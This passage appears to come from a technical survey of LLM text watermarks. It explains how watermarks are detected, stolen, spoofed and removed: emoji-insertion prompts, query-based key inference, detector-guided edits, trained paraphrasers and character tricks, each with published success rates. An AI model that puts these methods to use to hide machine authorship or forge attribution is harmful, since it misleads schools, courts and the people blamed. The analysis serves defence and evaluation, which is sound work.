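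A mark can also be designed so that the detector can find it at different spacings. *RMCW* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ties the mark to each token's position instead of the preceding words. A key sorts the vocabulary into 17 bins, and the sampling code favours one bin at each position. The sequence of favoured bins comes from a polynomial, so tokens at certain regular spacings should fit a simple curve. The detector takes 12 evenly spaced tokens at a time, checks whether at least ten fit such a curve, and repeats this at many spacings.

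Wang and colleagues tested the method on 500-token texts from Llama-3.1-8B with an emoji inserted after every word. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 95.5% of marked texts, compared with 1.9% for Aaronson's scheme and none for the green list. It caught 86.1% when it checked only adjacent tokens instead of searching over spacings.

However, Wang and colleagues added the emojis to finished text and left them there, whereas in Goodside's attack the user has the model write the emojis and then deletes them. Deleting them would leave uneven gaps in the sequence of positions, because some words take more tokens than others. The result shows that a detector can search for a distorted pattern, but not that this detector would find the watermark after Goodside's attack.

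### Requests that leave little choice

Many ordinary requests weaken the watermark. Among four examples of 200-token continuations from Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list experiment, passages about the Bee Gees and Google's search tools had z-scores of 12.7 and 11.9. A hockey update full of dates and times in a set format scored only 2.4, and a football report that the model had memorised scored −1.1. A user who asks for a filled-in form or a well-known text will get a similarly weak watermark.

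When the model only proofreads, it chooses even fewer words that can carry the watermark. Suppose a user submits an essay of 500 words and the model changes 20 of them. If 16 of the new words are green, and half of the other 480 are green by chance, the detector counts 256 green words instead of the 250 expected by chance, for a z-score of about 0.5. Even if the detector could test only the 20 new words, the z-score would be just 2.7.

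If a user pastes in watermarked text and asks for an exact copy, the watermark remains. The words and their neighbours stay the same, so the copy has the same z-score as the original.

In the survey *SoK*, Zhao and colleagues define robustness as requiring detection only when the reply has enough entropy. Under this definition, a scheme doesn't fail when it misses a proofread essay. This seems reasonable, because 480 of the essay's 500 words are the user's own, and flagging it as machine-written would be misleading.

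That defence doesn't work for code, because a program can leave the model few choices of token and still be entirely the model's work. Wang and colleagues tested four watermarks on 974 short Python exercises. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught between 12.8% and 37.2% of watermarked programs. The watermarks also reduced the share of exercises that Llama-3.1-8B solved from 46.7% to between 13.3% and 36.6%. A student who has a model do a programming assignment may therefore escape detection without trying to.

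Translation is a less clear case because the model chooses the words for the user's ideas. Whether a translated essay should count as machine-written depends on why someone is checking. Piet and colleagues class translation as a low-entropy task, since the original text limits what the model can write.

A provider could strengthen the watermark in predictable text by making the sampling code favour green tokens more strongly, without changing the green-list detector, but the text would get worse. Suppose every choice is between a right word with 99% probability and a wrong one with 1%. Raising δ from 2 to 5 would cut the length needed for detection from about 13,800 tokens to about 180, but the model would then write the wrong word about 15% of the time.

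### What the attack costs and how well it works

Inserting a symbol after every word at least doubles the number of tokens if each word is one token. The user pays for the extra tokens when the provider charges by use, and they count toward the limit on how much text the model can consider at once. For one school essay, neither the charge nor the limit is likely to matter. The user can delete the symbols with a single search-and-replace.

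The quality of the text matters more, because the model has to keep track of an argument while reading its own sentences with a symbol between every two words. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the attack depends on how well the model follows instructions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed ChatGPT producing text with emojis in December 2022, but found that swapping letters noticeably reduced its ability to write. These attacks should reduce text quality less as models improve.

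Few measurements have been published. In *On Evaluating The Performance of Watermarked Machine-Generated Texts Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2024) tried the emoji attack on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. They used 296 writing tasks (book reports, stories and fake news) and had another language model grade the text. Out of twelve attacks, they singled out the emoji attack as one of the four most effective against the green list with a seed window.

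Their results for Unigram are harder to interpret. They scored each watermark's robustness from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of texts still detected with the quality of the text. For attacks made before or during writing, Unigram scored 0.44 and the green list with a seed window scored 0.53. Under Zhao and colleagues' argument, Unigram should have scored higher. But the comparison doesn't show how often Unigram survived the deletion of symbols, because the scores also reflect text quality, and the green list's score also includes an attack that trains a copy of the model, which left the mark mostly intact.

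Most evaluations don't test prompts. Piet and colleagues explicitly exclude them, and the removal attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison from September 2026 all start from finished text. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026), which proposes an attack on the random number generator, describes attack research as working "almost exclusively at the output layer". A brief search found no measurement of the emoji attack or a substitution code on a model from 2025 or 2026.

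Results from Llama 2 may not carry over to current models, because current models follow instructions better and many write hidden reasoning before they answer. Such a model might draft the essay normally in its reasoning and then copy it out with emojis. If the sampling code had watermarked the draft, deleting the emojis would restore the draft's wording and its watermark. If the code watermarked only the final answer, the watermark would be weak even before the emojis were deleted, because copying a draft leaves little choice of words. How often models handle such requests this way is unknown.

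### Defences

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such prompts. But many similar requests are harmless. A language learner may want a translation after every word, a teacher may want a text in cipher for a puzzle, and a teenager may like emojis. Trained models also don't refuse every time. If a model refused 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

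Piet and colleagues suggest filtering prompts with separate software that looks for suspicious requests. This avoids relying on the model's own judgement, but innocent users could greatly outnumber attackers. If one request in 100,000 were an attack and the filter wrongly stopped one ordinary request in 1,000, it would stop about 100 ordinary requests for every attack it could catch. A user could also evade the filter by describing the disguise indirectly or introducing it over several messages.

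Normalising text means converting it to a standard form, for example by replacing lookalike letters and removing invisible characters. A detector that does this can undo disguises that are still in the text. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, removing the emojis before detection would have restored the original passages and their marks. But in Goodside's attack the user has already removed the emojis, so the detector has nothing to normalise.

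To defend against that, the sampling code would have to normalise the text while the model is writing it. It could skip emojis when it computes each seed, so that "overcast" gets its green list from "and" even with a star in between. The detector would then compute the same seed after the user deletes the emojis. This would stop the simplest version of the attack, but a user could ask for ordinary words as filler instead. The code might be able to skip a single filler word repeated after each word of the answer, but it couldn't safely skip filler that keeps changing, because those words might belong to the answer.

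A provider could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and let people check whether a text matches. Deleting emojis wouldn't prevent a match, because the software could ignore them in the stored copy too. If the prompt asked for a substitution code, the provider would also need to keep the prompt, which contains the codebook, and decode the stored reply before comparing it. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues object that such records need a lot of storage and cooperation between companies, and could expose private conversations.

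## What users can learn by querying the model and the detector

A user who gets "overcast" once in a sentence about the weather can't tell whether the text is watermarked, because the word is likely even without a watermark. But if the user has the model make the same choice hundreds of times, the pattern of answers can reveal a watermark.

### Testing for a watermark

As long as the provider keeps the same key, a given seed window always favours the same words. Suppose a user has the model choose between "overcast" and "gray" 100 times immediately after one filler phrase unrelated to the weather, then 100 times after another. Without a watermark, "overcast" should come up about 80 times in each set. In the textGrain example, it would come up about 90 times after a filler for which the key favours "overcast", and about 70 times after one for which the key favours "gray". An unmarked model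 would produce a gap that wide in about one of every 2,500 such comparisons. The gap appears because textGrain leaves the odds unchanged only on average over keys and seed windows, and each set of 100 uses a single key and seed window.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, built a test for green-list watermarks. They had models finish a sentence with one of four fruits, combined ten openings with nine fillers, and collected 100 valid answers for each of the 90 combinations. If a filler shifts the odds of a fruit in the same direction whatever the opening, a watermark is the likely cause. To check whether chance could explain the pattern, they shuffled the results 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled table showed an equally strong one. The test cost less than $3 at GPT-4o's prices.

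They wrote separate tests for two other designs. Some schemes read their random numbers from a fixed secret list, starting at a random place for each reply. A list with 256 starting places allows only 256 different replies to the same prompt, so 1,000 requests should produce about 251 distinct replies, where an unmarked model would produce 1,000. Other schemes remember recent seed windows and sample without the key when one recurs. A user can test for this with about 150 queries by comparing the model's choices after a fresh window with its choices after a repeated one.

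On seven open models, the green-list test gave a significant median result in 54 of 56 combinations of model and watermark settings. The test for secret lists succeeded in every run, and the test for remembered windows succeeded in 56% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and scheme. The tests had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, and they wrongly detected a watermark in 0% to 10% of runs on models without one.

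None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. After Google added SynthID-Text to Gemini's website and app, Gloaguen and colleagues detected the released version on Gemma-7B, a small open model. They found no sign of it in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which matched Google's account of where it was in use. They didn't test the website because collecting replies by hand was too tedious. These results predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks.

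Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, proposed Water-Probe, a single test for all these designs. For each question in a pair of similar questions, it measures how the ranking of possible answers changes when one filler in a pair replaces the other. The changes should be similar for both questions if a watermark causes them, and unrelated if they are due to chance. The score is about 0 when the changes are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

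Liu and colleagues tested eight watermarking schemes on nine open models, with 10,000 samples each. Scores averaged 0.03 without a watermark, 0.42 for the original green list and 0.85 for Aaronson's method. With fixed fillers, the test detected all six schemes that use a seed window but neither of the two that use a secret list. To detect those two, the researchers had the model begin its reply with a few random words, since replies that open with the same random words probably started at the same place in the list. This version detected all eight schemes but needed about 10,000 samples, whereas 1,000 were enough with fixed fillers. Neither version flagged any of the nine unmarked models, though nine is too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

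Providers now announce their watermarks, so detecting one reveals less than it did in 2024. Tests for a watermark are still useful to an attacker because they also reveal its settings. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the strength of the green-list bias from answers they already had, and used 5,000 more queries to estimate the length of the seed window.

### Mixing several keys

A provider can make the pattern harder to detect by picking a key at random for each reply. Liu and colleagues' version, Water-Bag, pairs each key with an inverse that cancels it. If a key raises the chance of "overcast" from 80% to 90%, its inverse lowers it to 70%, so the average over many replies is 80% after every filler. Random opening words can partly undo this averaging, because different keys tend to produce different openings.

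The table shows Water-Probe's scores for a green list on one model and how much the extra keys lower the detector's F1 score. F1 combines missed and false detections into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Keys, counting inverses | Score, fixed filler | Score, three random words | Score, five random words | F1 after rewriting by GPT-3.5 | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
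| 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.05 s |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.08 s |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.16 s |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.31 s |

With eight keys, the watermark is hard to spot but less likely to survive rewriting. The detector has to try every key and use the highest score, so a threshold of 4 would have to rise to about 4.5 to keep the same false-positive rate.

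Mixing ordinary keys without their inverses hides a watermark much less effectively. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected green lists that drew on three keys, because three random colourings of the vocabulary rarely cancel out.

### Stealing the marking rule

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) estimates which tokens the key favours. The method compares how often a token follows a given context in the watermarked model's answers with how often it does so in another model's unmarked answers. If "overcast" follows "and" 0.9% of the time in marked text and 0.5% of the time in unmarked text, the ratio of 1.8 suggests that the key favours "overcast" after "and". The method converts ratios of 1 or more into scores of up to 1, and lower ratios into a score of 0.

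The attacker then runs their own model and changes its token scores. Adding a multiple of the stolen scores spoofs the watermark, and subtracting it while the model paraphrases a marked text helps remove the watermark.

Longer seed windows make the counting harder, because any given sequence of three tokens is rare. Jovanović and colleagues therefore ignored token order, as the schemes they attacked do, and pooled evidence from parts of the window. Their main target was a green-list scheme with a three-token window that earlier researchers had considered safe.

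Collecting the answers cost less than $50 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and after that the attacker could produce any number of texts. Spoofing and removal each succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. On long texts, a popular paraphrasing model almost never removed the main target's watermark on its own, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time when it used the stolen scores. The attacker had no access to a detector or to unmarked text from the target model.

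An attacker who has stolen the watermark's rule can use it both to remove the watermark and to spoof it. This undermines one argument for wide seed windows, whose fragility designers had accepted because they expected wide windows to make spoofing harder.

The schemes in that study all change the average word probabilities, whereas SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal are designed not to. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta tried a similar attack on TextSeal. The stolen rule let them spoof most of the texts they tried when the window was two tokens long, but at most 3% when it was three.

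SynthID-Text uses a four-token window, so the same attack should do no better against it with a similar sample. Milis and colleagues don't report testing this, and they left out textGrain because OpenAI had released it only days earlier. Attack methods are also improving. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes a newer attack that learns from 10,000 watermarked texts, although it targets schemes that reweight token scores.

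### Reversing the meaning of a marked text

Spoofing doesn't always require knowing the key. Suppose a model's 200-word answer about a medicine contains 160 green words, for a z-score of 8.5, and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". At worst, the edit lowers z to 8.2 with a one-token seed window and to about 7.8 with a four-token window. The detector will still attribute the answer to the provider with high confidence, although the answer's most important claim is now the opposite of what the model wrote.

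In a piggyback attack, a user edits watermarked text to make a false statement while keeping the watermark detectable. *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024) summarises research showing that common design choices leave watermarks open to either removal or spoofing. It is hard to prevent both, because a student who corrects a typo and a forger who reverses a medical claim may each change only one word. A detector that counts green tokens can't tell these edits apart, so if it still recognises the watermark after the correction, it will also recognise it after the forgery.

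A provider could add a second, fragile watermark that breaks when someone edits the text. If the robust mark is present and the fragile one is damaged, someone has probably changed the text, though this doesn't show whether the change was harmless. The provider could also claim less for a positive result. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark that outsiders can verify, defines a positive result as showing only that the text contains authorised watermark evidence, not that the whole document is unaltered.

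### What a detector reveals about a draft

Someone who wants to remove a watermark normally has to guess when they have changed enough of the text. If they can query a detector that returns yes or no, they can keep editing until it no longer flags the text. If the detector also returns a score for each token, they can see which words to change.

Milis and colleagues measured how much this helps. They removed watermarks from 1,000 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 360 tokens, and tried to add them to 1,000 human-written answers. The detector's false-positive rate was 0.1%. A word-level attack replaced up to 10% of the words with plausible substitutes suggested by a small language model. The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the detector's whole key was public.

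| Attack and scheme | No detector | Yes or no | Score for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by word edits, Aaronson's method | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by word edits, green list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Removal by rewriting, Aaronson's method | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rewriting, green list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Spoofing by word edits, Aaronson's method | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
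| Spoofing by rewriting, green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |

Spoofing a watermark is practical when the detector returns token scores, but with only a yes-or-no answer it succeeded at roughly the level of chance. For removal, the yes-or-no answer raised the success rate by a few percentage points and let the attacker stop sooner, so the text changed less.

A detector that returns one p-value for the whole text reveals nearly as much as one that returns token scores. The attacker can submit the text with and without a word, and the difference between the p-values shows roughly how much evidence that word carried. This takes at least twice as many queries as using token scores, so a query limit would slow the attacker down.

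Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, showed that an attacker can forge a watermark using only a local model and a detector that reveals each token's colour. The local model proposes its likeliest next token, and the attacker checks with the detector whether it is green. The attacker uses the model's second choice only if it is green and the first is not. If half of all tokens are green, at least one of the two candidates is green 75% of the time. A text with 300 scored tokens would then have about 225 green ones instead of 150, giving a z-score of 8.7.

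All 1,000 texts built this way passed a watermark test with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Each took about 450 queries. The texts read only slightly worse than genuinely watermarked ones, with a perplexity of 5.7 against 5.2. The same approach worked on every text with the original green list and on 90% with a variant that uses a wider window.

The yes-or-no results may underestimate what a patient attacker could do, because attackers in Milis and colleagues' experiments used the verdict mainly to decide when to stop. A patient attacker could instead edit a text until it is right at the detection threshold, then change one word at a time to see which changes alter the verdict. Luan and colleagues note that researchers studied this kind of leak from yes-or-no detectors long before language models had watermarks. Milis and colleagues suggest limiting queries and giving random answers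 for texts close to the threshold, but they didn't test either countermeasure.

Even without a strategy, someone can submit unwatermarked drafts until the detector wrongly classifies one as watermarked. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 unrelated drafts give a 63% chance of at least one false positive.

### Publishing half of the key

As a compromise, Milis and colleagues propose publishing a detector for only one of TextSeal's two keys. Keeping the other key secret also lets the provider notice tampering.

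An attacker guided by the public detector's results changes the text's score for the public key more than its score for the private key. In untouched text, the two scores should be about equal. The provider therefore subtracts one score from the other at each token and tests whether the sum of the differences is further from zero than chance would explain. The test randomly flips the signs of the differences 50,000 times and counts how often the sum is at least as extreme as the original.

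The next table shows how often word edits fooled each stage. "Careful" attackers know about the tampering test and stop soon after the public detector returns the result they want.

| Attack | Fools public test | Fools test with both keys | Also passes tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, 10% of words, no detector | 32% | 7% | 7% |
| Removal, 10% of words, public token scores | 100% | 79% | 32% |
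| Removal, 20% of words, no detector | 63% | 27% | 27% |
| Removal, 20% of words, public token scores | 100% | 99% | 3% |
| Spoofing, 20% of words, public token scores | 99% | 85% | 19% |
| Careful spoofing, 20% of words, public token scores | 100% | 70% | 45% |

The tampering test works well against attackers who spoof too aggressively, but careful spoofing still succeeds almost half the time. The provider can therefore publish a yes-or-no detector at much lower risk than one with token scores. The test also can't detect edits made without looking at token scores, because they weaken both keys equally and create no imbalance.

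The public detector also works less well for honest users, because it has only half the signal. On full-length answers, it caught 91% of marked texts, compared with 98.3% for the full test, which uses both keys. On the first 100 tokens alone, it caught 25%, compared with 58% for the full test.

### Whether anyone should be able to check

The main argument for public detection is that a private detector makes everyone depend on the provider. A school, newspaper or court has to send the text to the company and trust its answer about whether its own model wrote it. Milis and colleagues add that public detectors would let platforms check text from several providers, and let people check whether an email came from someone's AI agent. They also argue that keeping the detector private protects the watermark less than it seems to. In their tests, rewriting with another model removed the watermark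 from 82% of texts without using a detector.

That last argument is convincing for removal but not for spoofing, which almost never worked without a detector or stolen rules. *DHMark* points out that if the public rule also lets people create marked text, a positive result no longer proves where the text came from. The private key helps only when the provider runs its own test, so a school or newspaper depends on the provider again when someone disputes the result.

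Cryptographic signatures could in principle solve this, because anyone can check a signature but only the key's owner can create one. Current versions are impractical for ordinary text. Luan and colleagues tested one that needed about 1,000 tokens to hold the signature and failed after synonym replacement or paraphrasing. It also made the text far worse, raising its perplexity from 5.1 without a watermark to 1,885.

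Luan and colleagues' own system, VOW, keeps the key private but removes the need to show the provider the text or trust its answer. It works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a signed record that commits it to one key and one statistical test.
2. The user's software splits the text into tokens with their seed windows and scrambles each pair with a random number.
3. The provider applies the key to the scrambled pairs without being able to read them, and returns a proof that it used the key it had committed to.
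4. The user's software checks the proof, unscrambles the results, counts the green tokens and computes the verdict.

With VOW, the provider can refuse to answer a detection query, but the check exposes any false answer. The user can also keep a record that a court could verify later. VOW detected 99.4% of watermarked 200-token texts, with six false positives in a million unmarked texts.

VOW tells the user the colour of every token, which is the information the spoofing attack needs. A provider that sees submitted texts could notice someone testing hundreds of nearly identical drafts, but VOW hides the texts. The provider can still see how many pairs a user sends and when. An honest check sends the whole text at once, while the attack sends its queries one after another, so limiting small requests might help. Luan and colleagues note that an attacker could combine requests by asking about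 many possible continuations in advance, though the number of queries would grow exponentially.

The harm from spoofing depends on what a positive result leads to. A student has no reason to forge a watermark on their own essay, but a classmate could forge one to get them into trouble. A person who checks an email out of curiosity loses little if the answer is wrong. For casual checks like this, a yes-or-no detector with a limit on queries seems worth the risk. Its result is a poor basis for punishing a student or blaming a company for a defamatory article, because the person who benefits from the accusation may have forged the watermark.

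## Removing a watermark by editing, paraphrasing or translating

A user with neither the key nor access to a detector can still change the finished text.

### The arithmetic of edits

Suppose a user replaces a random share e of the tokens in a text. With a seed window of h tokens, a position keeps its evidence only if the user changes neither its token nor the h tokens before it, which has probability (1 − e)^(h+1). At every other position, the token has the usual chance of being green.

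By chance, 50% of the tokens in a 200-token passage would be green. If 65% are green, the passage has 30 more green tokens than expected, so z is about 4.2. The table shows what happens when the user replaces a quarter of the tokens.

| Seed window | Positions that keep their evidence | z after editing | Length needed to bring z back to 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Unigram) | 75% | 3.2 | 360 tokens |
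| One token | 56% | 2.4 | 630 tokens |
| Four tokens | 24% | 1.0 | 3,550 tokens |

The detection score z grows with the square root of a text's length, so a text that keeps half of its watermark evidence per token must be four times as long to reach the same z.

Swapping single words throughout an essay weakens the watermark more than rewriting the same number of words in one paragraph. If the user rewrites 50 consecutive tokens out of 200, a watermark with a four-token window loses evidence only at those 50 positions and the four that follow. About 73% of the positions keep their evidence, and z is 3.1, compared with 1.0 when the 50 edits are scattered.

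A user can also dilute the watermark by adding unmarked text. If 150 marked tokens sit in a 600-token document, z is about 3.7 for the marked part but only about 1.8 for the whole document. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a detector that searches for the stretch of text with the highest z. It helped most when only a tenth of the document was marked. This detector needs a higher threshold because it runs many tests on one text.

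### An early dispute about paraphrasing

In 2023, two University of Maryland groups released results that seemed to contradict each other. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues concluded in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that paraphrasing defeats watermarks, while Kirchenbauer's group found that watermarks survive it.

Sadasivan and colleagues used the open model OPT-13B to continue news articles for about 300 tokens, watermarking the text with a green list that had a one-token window. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 99.8% of the passages. This fell to 80.7% after one rewrite by DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, or to 54.6% if the small chat model Llama-2-7B did the rewrite instead. Repeated paraphrasing reduced detection to below 50% after two rounds and below 20% after five.

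Paraphrasing made the texts somewhat worse. Paid raters gave 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases and 83% of Llama's at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the content. After five rounds of paraphrasing, perplexity had risen from 5.2 to 8.7 with DIPPER and to 10.5 with Llama. The facts mostly survived. A model answering questions about a set of test passages was right 97% of the time before paraphrasing and at least 95.5% of the time afterwards.

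Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and DIPPER each paraphrase text with a green-list watermark once. They also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages by hand to remove the watermark, and offered $100 gift certificates to the best. The students were better at removing it than either model, but the average student's text still became detectable after about 800 tokens at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

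The two groups disagree partly because they reported their results differently. Kirchenbauer's group mainly used AUC, the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. After machine paraphrasing, AUC stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that had 600 tokens before the rewrite. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 catches only about 20% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.9 catches about 30%. The two groups' findings on short texts are therefore fairly close.

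The rest comes from length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a paraphrase usually reuses some names and phrases from the original, and each reused phrase longer than the seed window brings its evidence along. If green tokens are a fraction ε more common than chance, the expected length needed to reach a given z is

T = z² (1 − g) / (g ε²)

where g is the share of the vocabulary that is green. With g = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, a paraphrase with 55% green tokens (ε = 0.1) needs 1,600 tokens. At 300 tokens its average z is only 1.7. So a detector can miss nearly all paraphrases of one length and catch most of them at another.

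Even when some of the watermark survives paraphrasing, there may not be enough text to detect it. If each round of paraphrasing left 60% of the surplus, five rounds would leave 8%, and the detector would need 165 times as much text as before paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 also tended to summarise long inputs, sometimes cutting them by more than half. A platform looking for spam might pool many posts from one account, but a teacher usually has a single essay.

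### Paraphrasers trained to remove watermarks

The paraphrasers in that dispute were not built to remove watermarks. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, asked how much better a paraphraser built for that purpose would do. They assumed that the attacker knows the provider's published algorithm but has no key, detector or samples of the provider's text.

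An attacker without the watermark's key can still train a paraphraser to remove the watermark. They first watermark text from a small open model using their own keys. Because they have these keys, they can check which paraphrases lose the watermark and still read well, then train the paraphraser to produce more like them. Training over many random keys leads the paraphraser to make changes that also work against a key the attacker has never seen, such as avoiding the original's word sequences.

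Diaa and colleagues tested this on texts of up to 512 tokens with four schemes, including the green list and Aaronson's method, at a false-positive rate of 1%. When both the provider and the attacker used Llama 2 models, at least 96.6% of texts evaded detection if the paraphraser was trained on the same scheme, and at least 94.3% if it was trained on a different one. They report consistent results for SynthID-Text and Unigram. Training the paraphraser took less than seven hours on one data-centre graphics chip and cost under $10.

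They also compared attacks on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, using Aaronson's method:

- Typos, contractions, word swaps and synonyms evaded detection less than 20% of the time.
- Untrained Llama-2-7B succeeded 61.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 86.1%.
- A trained Qwen2.5-7B model succeeded 97.3% of the time. An automatic judge rated its text 0.846 out of 1, against 0.837 for GPT-3.5's.

More text would not help the detector much against the trained paraphrasers. On texts of about 500 tokens with a green-list watermark, the typical p-value was 0.10 after an ordinary paraphrase and 0.4 after one by a trained paraphraser. Unmarked text would average 0.5.

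*RLCracker* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) describes a method that needs no detector during training, not even a home-made one. It trains a small model on 100 samples of marked text, using reinforcement learning to reward it for keeping the meaning and for moving its word choices away from those that the marked original encourages. A text counted as a success only if it passed as unmarked and scored above 0.7 on an automatic measure of similar meaning.

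The next table shows how often rewrites succeeded on text from Llama-3.1-8B. EWD is the green list with Lu and colleagues' entropy weighting.

| Scheme | GPT-4o, 500 tokens | GPT-4o, 1,500 tokens | Trained 3B model, 500 tokens | Trained 3B model, 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 49.8% | 6.8% | 78.5% | 98.5% |
| EWD | 71.0% | 10.3% | 93.3% | 73.0% |
| Green list with a wider window | 86.8% | 61.8% | 89.8% | 77.0% |

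The GPT-4o columns match the arithmetic. Plain paraphrasing fails on long texts when the window is narrow or absent, and works much better when the window is wide. GPT-4o succeeded on 88.3% of the 1,500-token texts marked with SynthID-Text, which has a four-token window. The trained model mostly follows the same pattern, but it does better on long Unigram texts than on short ones. This is odd because a watermark should be easier to detect in a longer text.

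Even without training, more capable models succeeded much more often. Against a green list with a four-token window, plain paraphrases of 1,500-token texts succeeded 6% of the time with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 46.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 49.3% with GPT-4o. Reasoning before rewriting often helped too. It raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on 500-token EWD texts from 39.3% to 76.0%. Watermarks that withstood the paraphrasers of 2023 may therefore fail against ordinary chat models now.

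### Avoiding the surprising words

*LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (Hwang, Park and Ok, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. The watermark key affects word choice most where the model had several plausible options, so the words to which another model assigns a low probability are the most likely to carry the mark. The user's own model rewrites the text while software makes those words less probable, which reverses the bias added by the provider's sampling code. The software doesn't need to identify green tokens exactly, as long as the tokens it suppresses are green more often than chance.

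Hwang and colleagues also proved a bound showing that a small, steady bias against green tokens is enough to make detection unlikely. If half of the vocabulary is green and the detection threshold is 4, a 230-token text needs at least 63.2% green tokens to be flagged. If the rewriter's average chance of choosing a green token is lower than this by δ, the detector flags the rewrite with a probability of at most exp(−Nδ²/2), where N is the number of tokens. With δ = 0.2 and N = 230, that is 1%. The bound is loose. For a rewriter that ignored the green list, δ would be 0.132 and the bound 13.5%, although the true rate is around one in 30,000.

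The tests covered seven schemes, including Unigram and Aaronson's method but not SynthID-Text, on 500 texts of 230 tokens each. At the schemes' usual thresholds, 98.0% to 100% of rewrites using the suppression evaded detection, depending on the scheme and the rewriting model. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites evaded detection 49.6% of the time on average with plain paraphrasing and 99.5% with the suppression added.

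The method makes paraphrases somewhat less faithful. The hardest scheme to defeat was SIR, which ties the green list to the meaning of the preceding text. Against SIR, a plain paraphrase by Llama-3.1-8B evaded detection 54.2% of the time, and GPT-4o rated its faithfulness 4.76 out of 5. With suppression, evasion rose to 99.6% and faithfulness fell to 4.24, where 4 means small differences in nuance but no factual changes. Suppressing the words more strongly did not increase evasion and lowered faithfulness to 2.94, where important details are wrong. On 600-token texts from a stronger model, the SIR detector caught 4.0% of rewrites at a false-positive rate of 1%, and faithfulness was 4.14.

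### Changing letters or languages

A user who wants to keep every word can change characters instead. One altered character can change several tokens and the seeds that depend on them, as with the Cyrillic letters in disguise prompts.

*Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared character changes (typos, deleted or swapped letters, invisible characters and lookalike letters) with word-level edits and paraphrasing, using five watermarking schemes and two models. When the attacker had no access to a detector, character changes removed the watermark with fewer edits than the other methods. An attacker with a limited number of detector queries could train an imitation of the detector and use it to choose where to make the changes.

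Readers notice typos, and a spelling checker will flag a Cyrillic letter in an English word. A detector that normalises text can also replace lookalike letters and remove invisible characters. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can get past any fixed clean-up by combining other kinds of changes, and their combined attack defeated the defences they tested. A combination that includes ordinary typos is hard to undo, but someone handing in an essay would have to correct the typos.

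At the other extreme, translating an English text into French with another model replaces nearly every token, so little of a watermark in the token choices can survive. Translating the text back into English is a weaker attack than it may seem, because literal translation software often restores the original phrases.

### Why reported success ranges from 14% to over 99%

*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested nine ways of changing text on 100 passages per watermarking scheme. The best attack on SynthID-Text, a rewrite by the paraphrasing model Pegasus, succeeded on 14% of texts. Most of the gap between this result and evasion rates above 90% comes from how the paper defined success.

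Ng and colleagues counted a SynthID-Text watermark as removed only if the basic score fell below 0.5, which is about the average for unmarked text. For Unigram, they required z to fall below 0. A detector with these thresholds would wrongly flag about half of all unmarked texts, so no provider could use it.

Their published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of the results at a false-positive rate of 1%. The thresholds would be about 0.522 for SynthID-Text and 2.7 for Unigram. If the scores follow bell curves, the success rates change like this:

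| Attack | SynthID-Text, reported | SynthID-Text, estimated at 1% | Unigram, reported | Unigram, estimated at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus paraphrase | 14% | 35% | 23% | 95% |
| Synonyms | 11% | 90% | 1% | 15% |
| Swapped words | 9% | 85% | 4% | 5% |
| Deleted words | 3% | 80% | 3% | 10% |
| Into German and back | 2% | 40% | 5% | 15% |

With the usual kind of threshold, simple word edits would defeat SynthID-Text on most of these passages, while Unigram would resist everything here except Pegasus. The formula for edits predicts this contrast. Ng and colleagues replaced up to 30% of words with synonyms, which should leave 70% of the evidence without a seed window and 17% with a four-token window. The average score kept 67% of its lead over unmarked text for Unigram and 15% for SynthID-Text. (The match is closer than one should expect, since 30% was an upper limit.)

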